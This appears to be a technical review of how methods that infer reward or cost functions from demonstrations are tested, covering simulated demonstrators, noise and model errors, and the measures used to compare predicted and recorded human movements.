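Levine and Koltun used reward loss for their simulated demonstrators, then asked people to drive a simulated car in three styles. Since no true reward existed for the human drivers, Levine and Koltun compared summary statistics of the learned driving with those of human drives they had kept out of the fitting. For the style that followed other cars closely, the learned reward produced an average speed of 97.5 km/h, while the person had averaged 115.3 km/h. Without a true reward, they could not tell how serious that difference was.

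Shahryari and Doshi also changed their measure when they moved from simulation to hardware. Their learner has to work out a patrolling robot's routine, partly from the sound of its movement, and then slip past it. In simulation they reported inverse learning error. With physical robots they counted the runs in which the learner reached its goal unseen. It did so in 7 out of 10 runs with their method and 4 out of 10 with a simpler one. These counts show that the learned reward was useful for this task, but many other rewards could have been just as useful.

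### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

Levine and Koltun tested in simulation whether their method can learn the right reward from a demonstrator who makes only local improvements. For example, a driver might take every bend perfectly but still choose the wrong road. The method uses only the shape of the reward close to the demonstrated paths, so it doesn't require the whole route to be the best one.

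One task was to move a point around a plane, and another was to control a simulated arm with two or more links. The true reward had a peak in the centre, four pits around it, and a penalty on large actions. To score a learned reward, the researchers compared paths from 32 random starting states that were not in the training data.

On the navigation task, both versions of the researchers' method reached the correct policy as the number of examples grew, whether or not the examples were globally optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL did not reach it when the examples were only locally optimal. Only a simulation could have shown this difference between the algorithms so clearly, because the researchers had to know that a better route existed. They had also supplied a grid of 25 features that could represent the true reward well, and nobody can guarantee that the features chosen for a person's reward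 will do the same.

### How much of a movement is enough?

Jin, Kulić and colleagues used a simulator to find out when part of a movement is enough to recover the weights. Optimality-residual methods have trouble with partial recordings because the best action now depends on what comes later. In the KKT conditions, the multipliers λ carry information about the later movement back to earlier times. If the recording stops early, the multipliers at its last instant are unknown, and a method that ignores them in effect treats the end of the recording as the end of the movement.

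The researchers keep those last multipliers as unknowns and eliminate all the earlier ones. This leaves a set of linear equations,

H · (w, λ) = 0,

where the table of numbers H, which they call the recovery matrix, depends only on the recorded section, the features and the model of the system. With k features and n state variables there are k + n unknowns. The overall scale is free, so k + n − 1 independent equations determine the weights. Each recorded instant adds as many equations as there are controls, though some may repeat what is already known.

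The simulated arm has two links and moves in a vertical plane. The problem has two features (the squared torques), four state variables (two angles and two speeds) and two controls. The method needs five independent equations, so three instants could be enough in principle. The true weights were 0.6 and 0.4, and the movement lasted one second, divided into 2,000 instants. With a little noise in the recording, the method needed 65 instants on average at the lowest noise level and 289 at the highest. The average weight error never exceeded 0.0018, which corresponds to recovering weights of roughly 0.601 and 0.399.

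A comparison on a simpler linear system shows why it helps to know the true weights, which here were (0.51, 0.85, 0.17). When the recorded section began late in the movement, the standard residual method settled on (0.02, −0.38, 0.92) and stayed there until the section reached the end of the movement. With the recovery matrix, the estimate settled on the right weights after about 20 steps. A researcher with human data might take the stability of the standard method's estimate as a sign that it was right. The negative weight should make her suspicious, but she wouldn't see one if the method forced weights to be positive.

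The number of independent equations can also reveal problems with the candidate features. If two different combinations of them explain the movement, the count stays below k + n − 1 however long the recording is. If an important feature is missing, the count will probably exceed k + n − 1, and then the only exact solution sets every unknown to zero. Noise can have the same effect, so the researchers have to choose a threshold for what counts as independent.

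### A point among obstacles and a simulated robot arm

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) introduces the algorithm MO-IRL and tests it against two other methods, PI²-IRL and IS-IRL. All three build on maximum-entropy IRL and need examples of worse movements to compare with the demonstration. PI²-IRL and IS-IRL start with 20 noisy variations on the demonstration, while MO-IRL starts with one movement, found by solving the forward problem with small arbitrary weights. MO-IRL then adjusts the weights in the rounds described in the first section, measuring closeness to the demonstration by feature values or cost.

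In the first three tests, a point mass had to reach a target among one, four or five obstacles. In the others, a simulated Kuka arm with seven joints had to reach around four boxes, with 37 weights to recover. In each case the researchers set the true weights by hand and generated one demonstration. They then used the true weights to calculate the cost of the movement that each method's learned weights produced:

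| Task | True weights | MO-IRL | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, 1 obstacle | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 1.80 |
| Point mass, 4 obstacles | 0.509 | 0.606 | 6.01 (missed target) | 6.39 (missed target) |
| Point mass, 5 obstacles | 0.497 | 0.561 | 0.578 | 6.09 (missed target) |
| Kuka arm, same task | 7.61 | 8.64 | 8.95 | 322.7 (missed target) |
| Kuka arm, obstacles and goal moved | 182.6 | 365.2 | 394.2 | 380.2 (missed target) |

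On the tasks with a demonstration, MO-IRL's movements cost between 1% and 19% more than the best ones. On the Kuka arm, it used 14 sample movements and took 22 seconds, while IS-IRL used 55 and took 51 seconds, and PI²-IRL used 20 and took 100 seconds. MO-IRL's samples were less varied than those of IS-IRL, but they included more useful failures. MO-IRL's first attempt at the task went straight through the boxes, which gave it a collision to learn from, whereas small variations on a good movement never include one.

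The last row is harder to interpret. The researchers moved the boxes and the goal so that the arm had to thread its way through, and MO-IRL's movement had twice the cost of the best one under the true weights. By this measure, the learned cost transferred badly. But that best movement hit the boxes, and MO-IRL's did not. The researchers had tuned the true weights for the original layout, where they worked well. PI²-IRL, which never reached the goal, scored slightly better than IS-IRL. A score under the true cost measures how faithfully a method has recovered that cost, not how well the cost describes the task.

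The results are also not evidence that MO-IRL recovered the weights. The paper compares costs and movements rather than weights, and many different settings of the 37 weights could fit a single demonstration. In the point-mass tests, for example, an obstacle adds nothing to the cost beyond a certain distance. If neither the demonstration nor any alternative with an otherwise low cost comes within that distance, the obstacle's weight can have almost any value. When Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues later applied the algorithm to human reaching, they had no true weights, so they could not fill in the first column of such a table.

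### The same model on both sides

The main weakness of these tests is that the simulated demonstrator fits the inference method's assumptions far more closely than a person does. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti used the same features, robot model and solver to create the demonstration and to learn from it. Jin, Kulić and colleagues solved the forward problem with a separate software package, but used the same arm and features for the demonstration and the inference. Bečanović and colleagues used a noisy simulation, but also kept the arm and features the same.

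Researchers who reconstruct objects from indirect measurements call this an inverse crime. According to *The inverse crime*, it occurs when someone uses the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to create synthetic data and to invert them. The inversion can then become trivial, because any error in the model is present in both steps and cancels.

For example, a method that assumes far-sighted planning returns k = 2 for the distance-halving controller from the previous section. That is correct for a simulated controller that plans far ahead, but twice the true value for a short-sighted person who moves the same way. Repeating the simulation with more data or other values of k would not reveal the problem, because the simulated controller always plans the way the method assumes.

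The test therefore supports the claim that the method will find the weights if people minimise a weighted sum of these features, with the body and kind of planning used in the simulation. It provides no evidence that people do this, and even perfect recovery in many more simulations would not make it more likely that they minimise squared torque.

The remedy is to create the data with a different model. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, calls the same-model test a natural first check, but for later tests it recommends using an independent forward model, or at least dividing the object into much smaller cells. *AdjointFlow* (2026) reports such a test of a method that reconstructs objects from scattered waves. The training data came from one numerical scheme and the test data from less accurate ones, which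 changed the simulated measurements by up to 10%.

Changing the numerical scheme is not enough if the physics stays the same. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), on inferring asteroid shapes, warns that generating and fitting test data with the same model leads to overconfident results and exaggerates how much detail a method can recover. It recommends also changing the surface physics and adding noise that isn't normally distributed. The equivalent for reaching would be to generate movements from an arm with muscles, slightly different limb masses and variable planning, then apply a method that assumes two rigid rods and perfect optimisation. Tests with noise or wrong features do part of this, but someone still has to choose the differences, and may leave out the ways real people depart from the model.

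### Why failure still counts

Failure on a simulated controller can be enough to reject a method, though success proves little about people. The simulation gives the method the best conditions it will ever have, with the right features, the right model of the body and a demonstrator that really does minimise a cost. If the method can't recover the weights there, we have no reason to believe the weights it estimates from human data. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, which covers models that combine brain recordings with behaviour, points out that a fitting procedure can give realistic-looking results and still fail this test. Its estimates would then not reflect reality even if the model were completely true.

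A large error can come from the method, the experiment or the solver, so the researcher first has to find out which one failed. In the scalar example with b = 1, a method that returns (2, 0) instead of (1, 1) has a large weight error, but the experiment is at fault, because no other method could do better from the same data. Recordings at a second value of b would fix this. A large inverse learning error is stronger evidence against the method, because the behaviour computed from the recovered reward is inferior even under the test conditions. Even then, the solver that computes the behaviour may be at fault, since it can fail to find the best policy for a good reward.

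According to the tutorial, some of a model's parameters may be recoverable while others are not, and only the recoverable ones are worth analysing in real data. For a reaching study, the simulation is therefore most useful before any participants are recorded. The researcher can simulate the planned reaches with several sets of weights and see which weights she can recover. If she can never recover the weight on elbow torque, she can add targets or loads that distinguish its effect from those of the other features, or leave it out of her conclusions.

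## Why do methods that work in simulation fail on human data?

Human recordings break several of the usual simulation assumptions at once. The cameras are imprecise, the body model is simplified, the list of features is a guess, and people move and plan imperfectly. If a method returns odd weights for a person, any of these could be the cause. To separate their effects, researchers go back to the simulator and break one assumption at a time.

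### Noise in the recording

Measurement noise harms optimality-residual methods most, because they put the noisy recording directly into the KKT equations. The gradients in those equations contain high-order derivatives of the joint angles, and differentiation amplifies noise.

For example, suppose a single joint turns through 30° in one second, starting and ending at rest. The true cost has a weight of 0.5 on squared speed and 0.5 on squared acceleration, with time in seconds. Away from the two ends, the KKT equation is

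−w₁·q″ + w₂·q⁗ = 0,

where q″ is the acceleration of the joint angle q and q⁗ is its fourth derivative. In the true movement, the two derivatives are equal at every instant and never exceed about 183, so the equation gives the right answer, w₁ = w₂.

If independent random errors of 0.1° are added to angles sampled every 0.01 seconds, an acceleration computed from three neighbouring samples has an error of about 2,400°/s², because the calculation divides by 0.01². The fourth derivative divides by 0.01⁴, so its error is about 84 million °/s⁴. Setting w₂ almost to zero now gives the smallest residual, because it removes the larger error. A researcher using this method would conclude that the person cares only about speed. The best movement for that cost has a constant speed of 30°/s, whereas the true movement reaches 45°/s in the middle. Smoothing the recording first would help, but the weights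 would then depend on how much smoothing the researcher chose.

A bilevel method compares the recording with the smooth movement that each set of weights produces, and never differentiates the recording. Random errors with an average of zero add the same expected amount to the squared distance for every candidate, so on average they don't favour any set of weights. The weights can still be wrong. In this example, equal weights and a cost of squared acceleration alone produce movements that never differ by more than 0.03°, much less than the noise in a single sample.

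*On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022) uses singular value decomposition to examine how noise affects the KKT equations. The decomposition shows how strongly the left side of the equations responds to each combination of the unknowns. Without noise, the combination containing the weights gives exactly zero. If a second combination gives nearly zero, a little noise can make it look like the better answer. Bečanović and colleagues cite this work as showing that very little noise can lead to a completely different set of weights for a two-joint arm, with large errors at only 0.1° of noise.

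More data may not help. Bečanović and colleagues also cite proofs that the residual method is statistically inconsistent, so its estimates need not approach the true weights as the number of noisy recordings grows. This is called an errors-in-variables problem, because the noise is in the quantities that multiply the unknowns. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024), in *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem*, correct for it and guarantee consistency for linear systems with quadratic features and noise that averages zero. Their guarantee doesn't cover an arm with several joints, because its dynamics are nonlinear.

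Noise can also hide a constraint. Suppose a person reaches until her elbow is fully extended. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) points out that a noisy recording has zero probability of lying exactly on such a limit. If the method then treats the limit as inactive, it has to explain the stop with the reward weights, even though her elbow joint caused it.

Bečanović and colleagues wanted a method as robust as the bilevel approach but without its nested loops. Their search adjusts the weights, the movement and the multipliers λ together to minimise the distance between the movement and the recording, while requiring the movement to satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. The noisy recording is therefore used only to compute the distance.

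They tested the method on their two-rod arm with five features and eleven noise levels per joint, from 0.1° to 10°, for a total of 121 combinations. The average run took 0.549 seconds, compared with 8.240 seconds for a standard bilevel method. The error in the recovered movement grew in proportion to the noise, with a median of 2.4°. The weight error was large at only a few noise levels, and in some of these cases the movement was still accurate. The researchers attribute this to features that rise and fall together, such as joint speed and joint jerk, and to fitting only one recording at a time. They used a single set of true weights, so the test doesn't show how often the weights would be wrong for other people or tasks.

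According to the same paper, researchers who use residual methods rarely solve the forward problem again with the recovered weights. Without that step, a failure like the one in the single-joint example could go unnoticed in a human study.

Dahmani and colleagues then tested human data with a method that also looks for the optimal movement closest to the recording and can handle limits on joint angles and torques. On five reaches by one person, it took 26.7 seconds on average, compared with 100.2 seconds for a bilevel method. The average joint-angle errors were similar, 4.2° and 4.4°, but for one starting posture the error was 8.7° with their method and 19.9° with the bilevel one. The researchers suggest that the features were inadequate for that posture. Inadequate features can explain at most the 8.7°, because both methods minimise the same distance with the same features. The bilevel search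 could also have reached 8.7°, so it must have stopped at a worse solution.

### A wrong body and superfluous features

Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019), in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, tested several kinds of error on the same simulated walker, which has a torso, two thighs and two shanks, with motors at the hips and knees. The true cost combined squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the rate at which the torques change. The researchers generated one step for each of four sets of weights, one with all weights equal and three that each emphasised a different feature.

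The inference method creates random variations on the demonstrated step and adjusts them to obey the mechanics of walking. It then looks for weights under which the demonstrated step scores better than every variation. It computes the optimal step for those weights, adds that step to the variations and repeats the process, up to 25 times. It returns the weights whose optimal step came closest to the demonstration.

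With a correct model, the average weight error was below 1%. The researchers then introduced four errors separately:

- random noise of 5% of each signal's range;
- a model with legs 10% too heavy and a lighter torso, so that the total weight stayed the same;
- a model that had to walk 10% faster than the demonstration;
- three distractors, which are features that played no part in the true cost: torso angle, foot height, and the difference between the step length and a fixed value.

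The method still identified the most important feature despite the noise, the heavy legs or the wrong speed. The distractors caused the largest weight errors. When the true weights were equal, the method gave substantial weight to two distractors, torso angle and foot height. The search had tried weights close to the true ones, but a mixture that included distractors matched the step slightly better.

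The movement error, by contrast, was highest with noise, which had the smallest weight error of the four conditions. With distractors, which had the largest weight error, the movement error was about ten times lower than in the other three conditions. A researcher with human data can see only the movement error, and so would trust the distractor run most and the noise run least.

Rebula and colleagues think their method may tolerate noise because its first step smooths the recording by replacing it with movements that a body could make. The results for the body model are harder to generalise, because 10% is a modest error and a person also has ankles and muscles.

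Some errors in the body model can't be detected by comparing predicted and observed movements. Suppose a researcher overestimates the mass of every arm segment by 10%. Every computed torque is then 10% too high, and every squared torque is 21% too high. If the recovered weight on squared torque is 17% too low relative to a feature such as hand speed, the two errors cancel and the total cost is unchanged. Solving the forward problem then gives exactly the right movement, but the researcher underestimates how much the person minds effort.

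Leaving a constraint out of the model can also distort the recovered reward. For example, a person on a treadmill has to keep up with the belt. If the model omits the belt speed, the recovered reward may include a preference for walking at that speed. Rebula and colleagues recommend trying models with different combinations of constraints, over a range of experiments, and checking whether the reward weights stay consistent.

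### Noise in the demonstrator

Unlike measurement noise, which appears after the movement, noise in the muscles and senses can influence what a person does, because the person can learn to allow for it. Muscle noise is signal-dependent, meaning that it grows roughly in proportion to the strength of the command. This gives people a reason to avoid strong commands even if they don't mind the effort.

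The scalar example shows how this distorts a weight. With b = 1, let each actual step scatter around the intended step u, with a standard deviation of c times u. The average squared distance after the step is then (x + u)² + c²·u², so the scatter has the same effect as an extra penalty on effort. The equation for p becomes

p² − (1 + c²)·p − k = 0,

and a fraction 1 − 1/p of the distance still remains after an average step. A controller that halves the distance has p = 2, so its effort weight is k = 2 − 2c². Without scatter, this gives the familiar k = 2. If the scatter is half the size of the step, k = 1.5. A method that assumes no scatter would still return 2, which is a third too high. With c = 0.2, the true weight would be 1.92, and the error would hardly matter.

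The variation between repetitions can reveal this mistake, but the average movement can't, because the variation grows with the size of the step. If the variation were constant, it would be harmless here, since it would add a fixed amount to the cost and not change the best action.

A second difficulty is that people's senses are imperfect, so a person acts on an estimate of where her hand is and how fast it is moving. The experimenter can't see this estimate, and the person can act differently from the same hand position when her estimate differs. The motion-tracking system may also record only the hand's position, not its speed.

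*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) includes both kinds of noise in the inference. For each candidate cost function, the method computes the best controller and the best way to estimate the body's state from noisy senses. It then steps through the recording, keeping a probability distribution over what the person might believe. At each instant, it calculates how likely the next recorded state is, then updates the distribution. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the recording, and the method returns the cost function that makes the recording most likely.

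The researchers tested it on simulated single-joint reaches with three unknown weights, on speed at the end, acceleration at the end, and effort throughout. Each test used 100 simulated reaches, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each setting of the weights. They compared the logarithms of the recovered and true weights:

| Noise assumed in the inference | RMSE of the log weights |
|---|---|
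| Signal-dependent, as in the simulation | 0.027 |
| Constant, set to the true average size | 0.702 |
| No signal-dependent noise | 1.766 |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are about 3%, a factor of two and a factor of six. The second row favors the simpler method, because nobody would know a real person's true average noise without knowing the true weights.

The test in the first row again used the same model to generate the data and to infer the cost, and the researchers supplied everything except the cost. The other two rows are more relevant to human data because they show how far off the weights can be when a method leaves out a well-documented property of human movement. Schultheis and colleagues also applied their method to recorded reaches by a rhesus monkey. The inferred weights produced movements that looked convincingly like the recordings, but there were no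 true weights to compare the inferred ones with.

### People who plan badly

Many human errors are systematic, unlike motor noise, which is random. People underestimate inertia, overrate their control over chance events and give too much weight to the near future. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares two ways of inferring rewards from simulated people with such biases, using randomly generated decision tasks and a driving task. One method had a correct model of the bias, while the other always assumed maximum-entropy behaviour, which treats errors as random. Wrongly assuming maximum-entropy behaviour harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did.

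In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. An observer who assumes she considered both concludes that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

Every model of human planning is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the recovered reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one pessimistic and one optimistic result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

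The pessimistic result applies to any task with continuous actions. For any recorded data and any assumed model of the person, there is a slightly different model under which the inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error. The two models can be as close as we like in every state and for every reward. But the second model has to be specific in a way that real biases rarely are. It changes the probabilities of exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, so that a recorded push of 2.31 newtons might be the most likely action while a push of 2.32 newtons is very unlikely.

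The optimistic result is a bound on the average error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D.

θ* is the list of true reward parameters, and θ̃ is the list inferred with the assumed model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the person's real behaviour with the assumed behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c (not the scatter in the scalar example) measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. The result requires c to be above zero, which rules out the contrived model.

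A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter guarantee, but the guarantee limits the squared error, so halving D lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29%. The guarantee also disappears when different weights produce the same behaviour, as (1, 1) and (2, 0) do in the scalar example, because c is then zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data determine a unique reward.

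They also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be far too loose to be useful. For example, in a task with five actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound on D is 900 when the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the researcher assumes 0.99.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In small grid worlds, simulated people didn't plan far enough ahead or underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. In the video game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these cases, small errors in the assumed model led to only small errors in the recovered reward.

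Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. The researchers first inferred it by assuming the players flew almost perfectly, then gradually mixed the imitation into their model of the players. The error in the inferred position fell as the model behaved more like the players.

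This is good evidence that accurate models of people help, but the test was easier than most human studies. The reward had one unknown parameter, the researchers knew its true value, and every mixture included some of the correct model. Someone modeling human reaching has no correct model to mix in, and a change that improves the fit may not bring their model closer to how people plan.

### Goals the researcher left out

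In all the tests so far, the true goal was among the candidates. If a person cares about something that isn't among them, no set of weights is right, but most methods return one anyway.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to detect this situation. They start from the maximum-entropy model and add a confidence parameter β:

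P(s | w, β) = exp(−β·C(s, w)) / Z(w, β).

At β = 0, all movements are equally likely. At a high β, the person nearly always chooses one of the lowest-cost movements. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights. They fix the overall length of the weight vector so that β has a consistent meaning. If some set of weights makes the demonstration one of the lowest-cost movements possible, a high β fits best. If the demonstration has a high cost under every set of weights, a β near zero fits best, which is a sign that the list of features may be incomplete.

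Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The candidate features were movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. The researchers told the participants what to care about, so they knew which reward function the method should recover.

The method recovered the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations in which the goal was to keep the cup away from the laptop. When people instead tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on its list of features, the method found no convincing weights and returned a low β, as the researchers had hoped.

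They then repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From these demonstrations, the method inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The listed feature had replaced the missing one, much as the distractors did in the walker study. Other participants' paths passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. Confidence in the wrong goal was lower when the method used all 12 demonstrations together.

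A low β can also be a false alarm. When the goal was to keep the cup close to the table, the optimal movement was to lower the cup immediately and then slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration fitted poorly even though the right feature was on the list. Taken together, all 12 demonstrations did indicate the right weights.

Bobu and colleagues used a similar idea for people who push the robot to correct it. They compare each push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A much stronger push than necessary suggests that the person was trying to change something else. In a test with 12 more people, confidence that the known features explained the push was significantly higher when people were correcting those features. They set the threshold for low confidence using pushes whose purpose they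 knew, so the method still needs some cases with known answers.

They also warn that a richer set of features makes missing goals harder to detect, because some combination is more likely to fit by chance. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (2022) addresses the related question of how well a set of features can represent a recorded movement.

### What a stress test should vary

In a useful stress test, the researcher runs the inference method exactly as planned for human data and changes only the simulated person and recording.

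| Source of error | What to vary in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Recording | noise from 0.1° to several degrees, followed by the smoothing planned for the real data |
| Body | the mass and length of each segment, separately and together; muscles instead of motors |
| Task | a speed requirement or joint limit that the method's model lacks |
| Goals | one true goal that is not among the features, and a true weight of zero on some that are |
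| Execution | scatter that grows with the command, and noisy senses |
| Planning | a short horizon, or wrong beliefs about gravity and inertia |

Researchers should test errors one at a time first, to see which assumption matters, and then in combination, because two errors can offset each other. In the scalar example, scatter of half the step size makes the effort weight a third too high. If the researcher also overestimates the mass by 10%, the weight is only 10% too high, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

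Researchers should report the error in both the weights and the movement for each run, since the walker study shows that one can rise while the other falls. The runs should also cover several starting positions, because testing from only one could have made the detector of missing goals look either reliable or useless.

The spread of the recovered weights across these runs also shows roughly how uncertain the weights are for a real person. Suppose the true weight on elbow torque is 0.4 and realistic errors produce estimates between 0.1 and 0.6. Estimates of 0.4 for one participant and 0.5 for another would then be no evidence that the two people differ.

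## How is agreement with human trajectories measured, and what does each measure miss?

A test against human data measures the difference between a predicted movement and a recorded one as a number. Berret and colleagues call the choice of measure an open question in motor control. The choice matters because a cost function can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Six ways to measure the gap

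In the formulas below, q(t) is the angles of the J joints at instant t, h(t) is the hand's position, v(t) is the hand's velocity, and T is the number of instants. A hat marks a prediction.

Joint-angle RMSE = √( Σₜ ‖q̂(t) − q(t)‖² / (J·T) )

Dahmani and colleagues compare their methods by the error in joint angle, averaged over the joints. This average counts every joint equally, although some affect the hand's position more than others. If the hand is 60 cm from the shoulder and 30 cm from the elbow, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves the hand by about 1 cm, and the same error at the elbow moves it half as far. Including joints that hardly move can also lower the average without improving the prediction.

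Hand-path error = (1/T) · Σₜ minᵤ ‖ĥ(t) − h(u)‖

Berret and colleagues distinguish a path, the line the hand traces, from a trajectory, which includes timing. One measure of path error compares each predicted point with the nearest recorded point, regardless of when the hand was there. Another is the area between the two paths. Neither depends on speed, so both miss errors in timing. They also miss errors in posture, because an arm with spare joints can trace the right path with its elbow in the wrong place.

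Velocity error = √( Σₜ ‖v̂(t) − v(t)‖² / T )

Velocity error is sensitive to timing, but it is zero for a prediction that stays a constant 5 cm away from the recording. Differentiating position to get velocity also amplifies measurement noise.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches both movements in time until they match as well as possible:

DTW distance = the minimum over alignments p of √( Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ‖ĥ(i) − h(j)‖² ), summed over the pairs (i, j) in p.

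In dynamic time warping, an alignment pairs the first instants of the two movements, then moves forward by one instant in either or both until it pairs the last instants. One instant can therefore be paired with several in the other movement. According to *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* (2018), Sakoe and Chiba, who developed the method, intended the warping to eliminate timing differences.

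Difference in feature totals = φₖ(ŝ) − φₖ(s), for each feature k

One measure compares feature totals, such as total squared torque, between the predicted and recorded movements. Maximum-entropy IRL makes the average totals equal during fitting, so agreement on the training data is weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct. Very different movements can also have the same totals.

Held-out likelihood = (1/n) · Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | w), over n movements kept out of the fitting

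The likelihood can account for how much people's movements vary. When Berret and colleagues' participants touched the bar, their endpoints varied about three times as much up and down the bar as towards and away from it. The likelihood therefore treats a prediction that ends 3 cm too high as no worse than one that ends 1 cm too far away. Berret and colleagues tried a measure of this kind alongside one based on position and curvature, and reached the same conclusions with both.

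However, the likelihood depends on the assumed scatter. If researchers estimate Z(w) from a sample of movements, it also depends on the sample. Suppose the recorded reach has a cost of 2 and the sample adds two alternatives with costs of 4 and 5. The recorded reach then has a probability of 84%. Adding a third alternative with a cost of 2.1 reduces this to 48%, although the weights and the recording are the same.

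### An early prediction and a displaced one

Suppose a hand moves along a line to a target at 3, and the camera records the positions 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. One cost function predicts 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, so the predicted hand starts and arrives one time step early. The errors are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of √(3/5), or about 0.77. Another cost function gets the timing right but predicts a path 0.77 to one side of the line. Its RMSE is also 0.77, so RMSE alone can't distinguish an error in timing from an error in path.

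| Measure | Too early | To one side |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-position RMSE | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Hand-path error | 0 | 0.77 |
| Velocity error | 0.71 | 0 |
| DTW distance | 0 | 1.73 |
| Difference in total squared speed | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in total distance left to go along the line | −3 | 0 |
| Likelihood, relative to a perfect prediction | 0.22 | 0.0025 |

The last row assumes independent, normally distributed scatter at each instant, with a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.5 across it.

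The early prediction has a DTW distance of zero because the alignment can pair its first 0 with both recorded 0s and its last two 3s with the single recorded 3, so every pair matches exactly. But a penalty on speed or duration is meant to explain when the hand starts moving and how fast it goes, and DTW removes that information. A researcher who relied on DTW could not tell whether the penalty's weight was right.

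Total squared speed doesn't reveal the error either, because both movements consist of three unit steps and one pause. The remaining distance does, because it adds up to 9 in the recording and 6 in the prediction.

DTW doesn't consistently remove the effect of timing. *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (Jain, 2019) shows that the distance between two series is zero exactly when they become identical after collapsing consecutive repeated values. The distance between (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is therefore zero. Yet their distances from (0, 2) are 1 and 1.41, because each extra instant in the wrong place adds to the sum. A pause can therefore add a lot to the distance if it happens away from the predicted path, though it adds nothing if it happens on the path.

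### How the measure can change the winner

*Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson, 2016) used dynamic time warping (DTW) to test predictions of how people reach in a shared workspace. Ten pairs of participants stood shoulder to shoulder at a table and placed coloured balls on pegs in a fixed order. The researchers learned a cost function from three groups of features: smoothness, distances between the two people's bodies, and distance from a resting posture. A motion planner then predicted each reach from the starting posture and the final position of the hand.

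They compared the learned cost with two costs they had set by hand. One contained only squared acceleration, and the other gave equal weights to squared acceleration and the 16 distances between the two bodies. They calculated DTW from the position and orientation of the hand, and again from the positions of five joint centres between the pelvis and the wrist. They left out joint angles because their flexible body model made that comparison unfair. These are the average scores when the planner kept updating its prediction as the other person moved, with lower scores being better:

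| Test | Compared | Learned cost | Acceleration only | Acceleration and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 motions to one goal, each left out in turn | hand | 15.5 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| | joint centres | 61.7 | 70.1 | 77.1 |
| 20 motions to several goals | hand | 9.5 | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| | joint centres | 46.4 | 40.3 | 55.3 |

On the 20 motions, the learned cost predicted the hand about 9% better than acceleration alone but the joint centres about 15% worse, so reporting only the hand would have made the learned cost look clearly better. The hand advantage is also small compared with the variation between motions, as the learned cost's scores had a standard deviation of 8.9. Mainprice and colleagues suggest that these shorter, more direct reaches were easier to imitate with the simple costs.

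They also measured smoothness. On the same 20 motions, the predictions were on average 10% to 30% smoother than the human movements, depending on the version. The DTW scores did not reflect this difference. The researchers think the recordings may be the cause, because people sometimes blocked the cameras' view of the markers.

A further experiment provides stronger evidence for the learned cost. Fifteen people did the same task beside a robot, which gave 2,120 reaches. The researchers predicted these reaches with the weights they had already learned from the human pairs, and the learned cost scored better than both hand-set costs in every run. Its scores improved over the first seven runs, which the researchers attribute to people hesitating less as they got used to the robot. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how DTW counts pauses.

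Two costs can match observed positions equally well but predict different torques. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, the composite and purely kinematic costs tied on both hand positions and joint angles. The researchers then compared them on an index of how much interaction torque, the turning force that one moving segment of the arm exerts on another, helps the movement. For people, the index averaged at least 0.5 in every condition. The composite cost's predictions were off by 0.18 on average, compared with 1.49 for the kinematic cost, which often predicted that interaction torque would hinder the movement.

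The test required no new measurements. It works because torque depends on acceleration, and a large error in acceleration can produce a very small error in position. For example, a half-degree wobble five times a second involves accelerations of almost 500°/s².

### Fitting and scoring with the same quantity

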